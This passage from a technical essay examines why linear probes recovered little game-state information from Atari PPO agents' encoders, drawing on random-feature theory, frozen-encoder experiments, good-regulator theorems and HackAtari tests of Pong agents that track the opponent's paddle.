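Allchin is an independent researcher who worked alone and discloses that AI models helped with the hypotheses, code and proofs. The code and the 153 automata are public, which makes the results easier to check.

### Agents that had mastered their games

The hardest cases for this view are Pong and Boxing, where the agents scored at or near the maximum but the probe recovered very little from their encoders. Low reward can't explain either result, and neither can a full collapse, because an agent that ignores the screen couldn't win every point in Pong.

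ST-DIM's lead over the PPO encoder was largest in Pong, at 0.70, and second largest in Montezuma's Revenge, at 0.69, where the agent never scored. The two leads were almost equal even though the agents had opposite results in their games.

A defender could reply that training can damage an encoder without harming play. Moalla and colleagues found that the rank declined in five games but performance collapsed in only three. In Pong, PPO keeps changing an agent's weights even after it wins every point, and those later updates might remove information that the policy no longer needs.

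This version of the view depends on when the variables became unreadable, which researchers could find out by probing a Pong agent's encoder throughout training. If the probe's scores rose while the agent was learning and fell after it mastered the game, continued training would be a likely cause of the drop. If they stayed near 0.09 throughout, the agent would have learned to win even though this probe could never read the variables from its encoder.

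## Why an untrained encoder scored higher than a trained one

Every PPO encoder starts with random weights. If the 2019 agents' encoders were initialized in the same way as the random encoder, a probe of them before training would have scored about 0.38 on average. After 50 million steps, it scored 0.27. Any explanation of the 2019 result therefore has to account for why the score fell during training, and why an untrained encoder scores so far above the majority classifier's 0.11.

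### Why a probe can read random features

A random feature is a fixed calculation on the input with randomly chosen settings, such as one unit of an untrained network. A single random feature contains little information about where an object is, but a linear probe can combine hundreds of them in a weighted sum. With enough random features, such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. If an object's position is such a function, a probe can recover it from untrained features.

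Kutluozen and colleagues give a formal version of this result. Let ψ_ω(x) be a feature with random settings ω whose size never exceeds K. Suppose each of k state variables is a weighted average over all possible features,

zⱼ(x) = E_ω[βⱼ(ω) ψ_ω(x)], with E_ω[βⱼ(ω)²] ≤ R².

R limits how large the weights β have to be. Now draw d features independently. If

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear readout with an expected squared error of at most ε, summed over the k variables.

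The proof replaces the average over all possible features with an average over the d features drawn. This estimate is unbiased, and its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d for each variable. Summing these errors over the k variables and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound.

For one variable with a variance of 1, K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 800 features. With R = 20, it is 80,000. These numbers are sufficient but not necessarily required, so fewer features may be enough in practice. A probe also has to learn the right weights from a limited number of frames.

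R tends to be large for small objects. For any two frames x and x′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(x′)| ≤ R √(E_ω[(ψ_ω(x) − ψ_ω(x′))²]).

The square root measures how differently the random features respond to the two frames. Two Pong frames with the ball in different places share almost all their pixels, so this difference is small. R must then be large for the readout to give two very different ball positions.

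### Tests on simulated data and drawn scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the result in a simulation with two known variables. They passed the variables through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both variables from its features with an R² near 1, even when its weights were random. The probe did equally well on a trained network of that width, so its score could no longer be used to tell whether the network had learned anything.

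The untrained image network mentioned earlier was a version of DINOv3, a vision model. The researchers compared it with the pretrained model on drawn scenes containing four people and two animals. The probe had to recover 12 position coordinates from 768 features. The table gives the probe's R² for both networks.

| Network and probe | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, fixed penalty, people | 0.89 | 0.41 |
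| DINOv3, fixed penalty, animals | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| DINOv3, fixed penalty, all positions | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| DINOv3, tuned penalty, all positions | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, tuned penalty, all positions | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Pretraining helped DINOv3 considerably, especially with the animals, which are smaller than the people. Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights narrowed the overall gap, but a gap remained for the animals.

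ResNet-50 is a closer comparison for Atari than DINOv3 because it is a convolutional network, while DINOv3 is a transformer. The untrained ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the pretrained one, and a probe of the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, scored higher still, with an R² of 0.995. In these scenes, a network can therefore score well by preserving information that a probe can already read from the pixels. The researchers leave ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because its untrained normalisation layers make the comparison less clean.

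### What convolution preserves

Anand and colleagues suggest that the random encoder did well because of the structure of convolutional networks. When an object moves, a convolutional filter's response to it moves too, even if the weights are random.

The encoder in Norton's agents has three layers that move their filters 4, 2 and 1 positions at a time, so neighbouring cells in the final 7 by 7 grid correspond to places 8 pixels apart on the shrunken screen. If an object moves 8 pixels across an empty background, the same 64 numbers appear one cell over, except near the edges. A smaller movement changes the numbers within the cells, because the object overlaps different parts of each filter. A weighted sum of the grid can estimate the object's position from both kinds of change.

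The 2019 encoder also has a final layer that combines the grid into 256 features. With random weights, this layer roughly preserves the distances between frames, but each feature mixes contributions from the whole screen. A large object affects many cells and strongly influences the features, while a ball changes only a few pixels, so other movement on the screen can easily obscure its effect.

The random encoder's scores on the PPO agents' frames fit this explanation. The last column of the table gives the random encoder's gain over the majority classifier as a share of the supervised encoder's gain.

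| Category | Majority | Random encoder | Supervised | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5% |
| Agent's position | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 32% |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 46% |
| Miscellaneous | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 53% |

Most of the drop from the random encoder's 0.38 to the PPO encoders' 0.27 must come from categories other than small objects. For small objects, the random encoder scored only 0.03 above the majority classifier, so training had little to remove. An agent can often play without knowing the game score, but it usually needs to know its own position.

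The F1 scores probably understate how much information a random encoder preserves. The 2019 random encoder had an F1 of only 0.10 in Pong. But Norton fitted linear regressions to the 3,136 outputs of six random encoders in the same game, using half of the recorded frames. When tested on the other half, the regressions predicted the ball's position and the paddles' heights with an R² between 0.832 and 0.985.

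These results are compatible because errors of a few pixels barely lower R² but make most exact guesses wrong. The comparison is rough, since Norton's encoders also differ from the 2019 ones in input and output.

### Information removed or reshaped

The PPO encoders had the same architecture as the random encoder but a lower average score, which suggests that training either removed some of the information the random encoder preserves or made it harder to recover with the probe.

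If training removed information about the game variables, that would favour the view that reward leaves them out. But a narrow learning signal explains a lack of improvement better than a loss, so something must also have overwritten the features. One possibility is that changing a filter to improve its response to one object also changes its response to everything else on the screen. PPO's loss doesn't penalise the encoder for losing a variable that the agent doesn't currently need.

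Training without reward can also make an encoder score lower than a random one. On the PPO agents' frames, the variational autoencoder, which was trained without reward, scored below the random encoder in 10 of the 22 games. In Freeway it scored 0.02, compared with 0.36 for the random encoder. ST-DIM scored below the random encoder only in River Raid, by 0.03. The PPO encoders did so in 20 games, so training with reward may make a score below the random encoder's more likely.

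In games where the agent earned no points, the encoder could instead have lost information about the game variables because its representation collapsed, which would suggest that the agents were badly trained. This explanation is less plausible in Boxing, where the agent played almost perfectly but its encoder still scored well below the untrained one.

Reshaping would favour the view that the probe misses information. Norton provides evidence that PPO changes an encoder's output greatly, using a measure called the offset:

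offset = (length of the average output) / (spread of the outputs around that average).

A large offset means that the outputs for different frames are all close together and far from zero. In Pong, the offset started between 24 and 34, and training reduced it to about 0.4. The offset first fell below 2 within about 1.5 million agent steps in all twelve runs with trained encoders and unaltered screens (six in Pong and six in Breakout).

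A lower offset alone should not make a variable harder to read, because a linear probe can subtract a constant. If anything, a large offset can slow a probe's training, which would have disadvantaged the random encoder. The drop does show that the outputs came to vary much more relative to their average. If most of the new variation relates to reward, a briefly trained probe could find the positions harder to read. Norton didn't measure how much of the new variation relates to positions.

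A probe can read positions from an encoder's features even when positions account for little of the variation in those features. Kutluozen and colleagues found that the 12 coordinates explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the untrained DINOv3's features, compared with 18 per cent in the pretrained model's. A tuned probe could still predict most of the coordinates' variation from the untrained model. A small share would therefore explain the PPO encoders' scores only if positions explained even less of the variation in their features than in the random encoder's, or if the 2019 probes were poorly trained.

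### Agents whose encoders never learn

Norton trained PPO agents with frozen random encoders in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. The encoder feeds two trained layers of 64 units, which feed separate branches for the policy and the value estimate. Each branch has two more trained layers.

An earlier study, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents like these can play well after long training. Besides the five strong Pong agents mentioned earlier, it includes three Breakout agents that scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent with a trained encoder. But the Pong agents took at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero, and the Breakout agents trained for 400 to 853 million steps.

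The Breakout scores also came from a version of the game with sticky actions turned off. When this setting is on, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. When the researcher tested the agents with sticky actions, their scores fell by 41 to 93 per cent, so their high scores depended partly on the game responding in exactly the same way each time.

Norton suspected that the slow learning came from the layer after the encoder. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so a random encoder's outputs have a large offset, and many units in the next layer die. Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame to reduce the offset. The table compares six networks in four settings, each trained for 50 million steps without sticky actions.

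| Encoder | Screens | Pong: millions of steps to a score of 18 | Breakout: average score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | unaltered | not reached | 15–27 |
| Frozen | average subtracted | 3.3–4.6 | 21–24 |
| Trained | unaltered | 2.8–4.6 | 219–241 |
| Trained | average subtracted | 1.7–2.3 | 226–254 |

In Pong, an agent can evidently play well even if its encoder learns nothing. Once Norton subtracted the average screen, agents with frozen encoders learned about as fast as agents with trained encoders did on unaltered screens. In Breakout, subtracting it didn't close the gap, and agents with trained encoders scored about ten times as high on average. The Space Invaders runs tested how the offset affects the next layer and did not compare frozen with trained encoders. Most settings had only one run per encoder, but three runs per encoder confirmed the main Pong comparison.

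These results don't show that the 2019 agents could have played with frozen encoders, because those agents have only linear heads after the encoder, so the encoder must do all the nonlinear computation. In Norton's agents, the trained layers after the encoder can do that computation without changing the encoder's output. PPO was therefore more likely to reshape the encoder features in the 2019 agents, which are the features Anand and colleagues probed. This is consistent with the probe missing information, but it doesn't rule out that training removed the information.

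### Probing the encoder throughout training

The missing experiment would combine two tests suggested earlier by probing every layer of one agent's encoder repeatedly, from its initial random weights until the agent has mastered the game. Each probe should use the same saved frames. The agent visits different situations as it improves, so if the frames changed too, a change in the score could come from them rather than the encoder.

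Many of the checkpoints should come early in training. In Norton's Pong agents with trained encoders, the number of active units in the layer after the encoder fell to between 16 and 23 of 64 within the first 0.5 million steps, but returned to 63 or 64 by the end. Probing only before and after training would miss a temporary change like this.

If the researchers keep the 2019 F1 score, Boxing would be a better first choice than Pong, because the random encoder's score of 0.30 is high enough for a fall to be visible. They should also fit regression probes and small nonlinear probes at each checkpoint. If the F1 score fell while the other probes still recovered the boxers' positions, training would have changed how the information was encoded. If all the probes got worse as the agent improved, it would be more likely that training had removed the information, which would support the reward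 view. A fall that came with a collapse in the features would point to a problem with training.

Probing every layer would also show whether the change was confined to the final layer or whether training had altered the convolutional filters themselves.

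## Whether playing well requires readable game variables

The low probe scores in Pong and Boxing would be hard to believe if playing well required readable game variables. A well-known theorem gives this requirement less support than its title suggests. The title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but "model" means much less in the theorem than in ordinary use. Two later results use stronger meanings of "model", but they apply to agents quite unlike the ones that Anand and colleagues probed.

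### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to a system. The system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. In Pong, for example, S could be the path of the approaching ball, R the place where the agent puts its paddle, and Z a return or a miss. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the entropy of Z is as low as possible, meaning that outcomes are as predictable as they can be.

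In any given state, all of an optimal regulator's responses must lead to the same outcome. Suppose it sometimes gave response r₁, leading to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, leading to a different outcome z₂. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting slightly towards whichever is more common overall, so it would not be optimal. For instance, two equally common outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, but a 60 to 40 split has only 0.97 bits. Since all the responses in a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one without affecting Z. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives exactly one response in each state, so its response is a function of the state, R = h(S).

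For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model of the system if such a function h exists. By this definition, any Pong agent that always takes the same action in the same state is a model of Pong, whatever its features contain. It could calculate the action from the exact positions of the ball and paddle or from the difference in their heights, or it could look up the action in an enormous list of screens. An agent that chooses at random between equally good actions is not a model in this sense, but Conant and Ashby regard such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

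The function h also maps in the wrong direction for a probe, because it gives the action for each state, while a probe must infer the state from the features. Many different Pong states call for the same action, so one can infer little about the ball's position from the action. Low entropy also doesn't imply good play, since an agent that loses every point has the same outcome entropy, zero, as one that wins every point.

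*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to systems in which chance also affects the outcome. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that Artificial Life, a field that builds systems with lifelike behaviour, has produced many examples that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem concerns how an observer can interpret an agent that performs a regulation task, and that interpretation doesn't have to correspond to anything a linear probe can read.

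### Memory and a choice of tasks

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the 1970 notion of a model "rather silly", because a regulator that receives the system's state and copies it would qualify. In the repaired version, the regulator first receives data X about the system and stores a summary, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, and chooses its response using only M and Y. Y determines which task the regulator faces, so M must hold enough information for every task that Y might select.

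The result requires four conditions:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions, measured by expected utility;
- the data arrive in at least two stages, so the regulator has to store something from the first;
- storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible;
- the tasks are varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one Y makes the best response differ.

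Under these conditions, M is equivalent to P(S|X), the probability of each possible state S given the first data X. If two values of X imply the same probabilities, then in every task the same response is best for both, so a regulator that stores as little as possible will not distinguish them. But if the probabilities differ, some task calls for different responses, so M must distinguish the two values.

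If the frame is X and the 256 features are M, the 2019 Pong agent comes close to meeting this regulator's first condition, because it won every point, but it fails the others. The heads choose an action from the features immediately, without a later input. PPO doesn't penalize the encoder for storing information, and 256 features stored as 32-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits. Most importantly, the agent only ever has one task.

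By the same argument, when there is only one task, M is the abstraction described earlier that preserves only the optimal action. The value head acts like a second task, so M also distinguishes frames with different expected returns. These tasks require the ball's position only insofar as it affects the optimal action or the expected return.

A different set of tasks would require M to record the ball's height. Suppose that after each frame, someone names a row of the screen and the agent must say whether the ball is above it. If the ball is at different heights in two frames, the correct answers differ for at least one row, so M must distinguish the frames. If the questions used only six rows, M would only need to record which of seven bands the ball is in.

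Even then, a linear probe might fail. Wentworth proves that M determines the probabilities, but M can encode them in any form.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a stronger definition, in which a model is an estimate of the transition probabilities P, the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. With accurate estimates, one can simulate the environment.

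The agent receives the current state and a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal with n steps has depth n. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.25, the agent's chance must be at least 0.6.

Richens and colleagues then prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate of each transition probability, with an error of at most

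√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.25 for goals with 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. The proof uses either-or goals. An agent that rarely fails has to choose the option more likely to succeed, so each choice gives some information about the transition probabilities, and many choices together make it possible to estimate them closely.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This happened even though the trained agents failed some goals completely, which the theorem doesn't allow.

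A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in their next step. The policy of such an agent gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, so the agent doesn't need a world model.

A single-game Atari agent looks further ahead than that, but it has no input for a goal. The Pong agent only tries to maximise its score, so it can't be given a choice between two goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state, but the 2019 agents' single frames don't show it.

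Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Brooks's argument in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. That argument still fits an Atari agent fairly well. Each new frame shows where the ball is, so the agent can react to it without predicting or remembering its position.

| Result | Agents it covers | What it proves | The 2019 Pong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
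| Conant and Ashby | optimal regulators without unnecessary randomness | each state has one response | can meet the definition whatever its features contain |
| Wentworth | optimal regulators with costly memory and varied tasks | the memory is equivalent to P(S\|X) | has one task and no later input |
| Richens and colleagues | agents that reliably achieve many goals | the policy determines the transition probabilities | has one goal and sees only one frame |

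Even an agent that met every condition in the last row could have a low probe score, because Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices rather than its internal activations. They also note that an agent may know more about its environment than its choices reveal, perhaps because it plans badly. In that case, a probe might find knowledge that their method misses.

Low probe scores therefore don't contradict any of these theorems. If the measurement is sound, the Pong result is a counterexample to the claim that an agent can master a game only if a linear classifier can read the exact game variables from its encoder's last layer. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that good play requires some information about the ball, or the claim that an agent able to pursue many goals needs a world model.

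### Readability and learning speed

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* measured the readability of the state and the agents' performance in the same runs. The puzzles have nine squares, one of them empty. Each training run uses a fixed pool of 1 to 100 pictures, and larger pools make the visual task harder. The correlation of −0.81 mentioned earlier comes from agents trained with different pool sizes for at most 10 million steps.

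Much of that correlation could come from differences in pool size. A larger pool makes the tiles harder to recognise and the puzzle slower to learn, so the two measurements would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing only agents with the same pool size removes this influence. Across the eleven types of agent, the published averages then give a correlation of −0.45 for pools of one picture, −0.28 for five and −0.58 for ten. These correlations are still negative, but they are weaker, and with so few agents they could be partly chance.

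Individual agents show why even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that readability is necessary or sufficient.

| Agent | Pictures | Probe accuracy | Steps to 80% success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a variational autoencoder | 5 | 78% | 5.3 million | 100% |
| SAC | 20 | 81% | 4.5 million | 98% |
| SAC trained on randomly altered images | 10 | 90% | 0.8 million | 100% |
| PPO with an encoder pretrained on the same pictures | 10 | 90% | 9.2 million | 38% |
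| SAC with reward and transition prediction | 10 | 82% | not reached | 3% |

The first agent solved every puzzle even though its probe was wrong more than a fifth of the time. The third and fourth agents had almost the same probe accuracy, but one learned more than ten times as fast. They used different algorithms, so the gap may come from how well each learned to choose moves from similar features.

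Doing well on this task does seem to require a minimum probe accuracy. No type of agent with a probe accuracy below 78 per cent solved more than 47 per cent of its puzzles. This makes sense because a sliding puzzle has much less irrelevant state to discard than Pong.

The researchers also gave some agents the true arrangement of the tiles instead of a picture. PPO then needed 0.66 million steps, compared with 1.75 million when it learned from a single picture and 7.80 million from five. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers directly changed the agents' access to the state. But SAC needed about twice as many steps with the true arrangement (0.67 million) as with a single picture (0.33 million). The researchers suggest this might be because they used different networks for the two inputs.

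### Probes for reward and action

The features an agent needs to make good decisions may differ from those that reveal the game's state. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained one linear probe to predict whether a frame comes with a reward and another to predict which action a fully trained agent would take. They point out that earlier studies that probed for state variables had not shown that probe scores predicted how well an agent would play.

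They pretrained encoders on 1.5 million frames from nine Atari games, without using the games' rewards, and froze them. After probing the features, they trained agents on the same frozen encoders for 100,000 steps per game. They measured performance by the human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score),

so 0 means random play and 1 means human level.

Zhang and colleagues report a significant rank correlation between the reward probe and later performance (p < 0.001). Rank correlation compares only the order of the encoders, so a value of 1 means that the probe puts them in the same order as the game scores. Calculated from the nine encoders in their results table, the correlation is 0.92 for the median score and 0.93 for the mean of the middle half of the scores, which is a more robust average. For the action probe, they report lower correlations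 of 0.57 and 0.39, although the same calculation from the table gives 0.63 and 0.53.

| Encoder | Reward probe, F1 | Action probe, F1 | Average human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward-probe score | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Highest action-probe score | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Highest reward-probe score | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

These results suggest that a probe can predict performance without testing for any labelled game variable. In Boxing, one of the nine games, a reward probe could do well with features that encode only the distance between the boxers. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these probes with probes for positions, so their study can't show that reward is a better target.

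Their encoders also learned without the games' rewards, unlike the 2019 PPO encoders. An action probe on the PPO encoders would be almost guaranteed to succeed, because a probe with the same weights as the agent's linear policy head would reproduce the action probabilities exactly, even in Pong, where the state probes did very badly.

### State and action in the same features

In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two video encoders with identical architectures on recordings of a simulated walking figure. One learned to reconstruct the video, and the other learned to predict the features of masked parts from the visible parts. Kosova and Croce probed each encoder for both state and action.

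The researchers froze both encoders, then fitted linear probes for 24 physical state variables and for the agent's six action values. They also trained a separate network on each encoder to predict how that encoder's features would change.

| Measurement | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| State, R² | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Action, R² | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Error one step ahead | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Growth of error over long predictions | 8.0 times | 6.5 times |

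The last row compares the network's error when it builds on its own earlier predictions with its error when it receives the true features at each step. Errors grew less with the predictive encoder, although a probe recovered much less of the physical state from it. Its features also changed less when the researchers added noise to the video. Less readable features can have advantages.

Kosova and Croce did not train an agent on either encoder, so it isn't known which would have led to better walking. They used small models and a single environment. Growth in error is relative to each encoder's starting error, so a lower figure doesn't by itself mean the long predictions were more accurate.

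The action results show that how well a linear probe recovers information depends heavily on the form in which it is encoded. The recorded agent chose its actions from the true state variables, using a network with nonlinear layers. Information about the state therefore also informs about the action, but linear probes recovered the state better than the action from both encoders. In the 2019 agents, by contrast, a linear probe could always recover the action probabilities.

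### Winning at Pong by following the opponent

An agent can also win by using something that usually moves with the ball. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height approximates the ball's. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments by some of the same researchers in which Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid that paddle, or froze it after it returned the ball, the agents could no longer catch the ball.

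*HackAtari* makes such tests repeatable by changing a game's memory while it runs. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 21 moves the paddle, but changing byte 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. The software compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine the ball's direction. It keeps the opponent's paddle where it last hit the ball while the ball travels towards the agent, and lets the opponent play normally at other times.

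Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, with three runs per setting, and tested them on the original and altered games. The table shows some of the agents' average scores.

| Game and change | Original game | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered | Random play on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
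| Boxing: agent can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Freeway: all cars have the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |

The Pong change leaves the ball fully visible and makes the opponent less mobile. Human players scored about the same on both versions, −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the altered one, so the altered game is probably not harder. PPO could also learn to play it well. The agents trained on the original game evidently relied on the opponent's movement, although they still did better than random play and may have used the ball to some extent.

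The results from the other games are harder to interpret. In Boxing, human scores also fell, from 0.6 to −12.8, so losing an arm makes the game itself harder. A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes which routes are good, so an agent that had learned fixed routes would fail even if its encoder recorded every position. The Freeway result is closer to Pong's, because changing the cars' colours doesn't change how they move, but the drop is much smaller.

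### What a stand-in does to a probe

Suppose the centre of the opponent's paddle is always within 6 rows of the ball, with all 13 possible differences equally common. Suppose also that the agent's paddle reaches 8 rows above and below its centre. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's would return every ball, even if its encoder ignored the ball.

A regression probe that always predicted the ball to be level with the opponent's paddle would still get an R² of about 0.99 if the ball's height had a standard deviation of 40 rows. A classifier making the same prediction would be exactly right only once in 13 frames, for an F1 of about 0.08.

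This complicates the test for coarse positions proposed earlier. A high R² could mean that the encoder stores the ball's approximate height, or that it stores the height of the opponent's paddle and the probe uses that to estimate the ball's. To separate these cases, one could predict the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, subtract that prediction from the true height, and train a probe on the difference. If the encoder stores only the paddle's height, this probe should fail.

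The stand-in doesn't fully explain the 2019 Pong score either. The opponent's paddle has its own labelled category, so if the probe had recovered its height perfectly, Pong's average would have been at least 0.25, not 0.09. An agent that relied on this paddle must therefore have stored its height imprecisely, in a nonlinear form, or only relative to the agent's own paddle.

It is also unclear whether the 2019 agent used the same strategy, since it saw one full-size frame at a time, while the *HackAtari* agents saw four shrunken ones. The opponent's paddle might have been even more useful to the 2019 agent, because a single image of the ball can't show whether it is moving up or down. If the paddle lags behind the ball, the gap between them indicates the direction.

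As with the altered versions of Breakout, a drop in score doesn't show whether the encoder fails to represent the ball or the policy head ignores it. Maps of the screen areas that influence an agent's decisions don't show this either. Delfosse and colleagues point out that such maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which could mislead an observer into thinking that the agents understood how to return the ball.

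Combining the altered game with probes would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train a regression probe to predict the ball's position from frames of ordinary Pong, then test it while the opponent's paddle stands still. If its predictions stayed near the paddle while the ball moved away, the probe would have been relying on the paddle to locate the ball. Researchers could also freeze the encoder and retrain only the policy and value heads on the altered game. If the agent learned to catch the ball again, the encoder must already have captured enough information about it.
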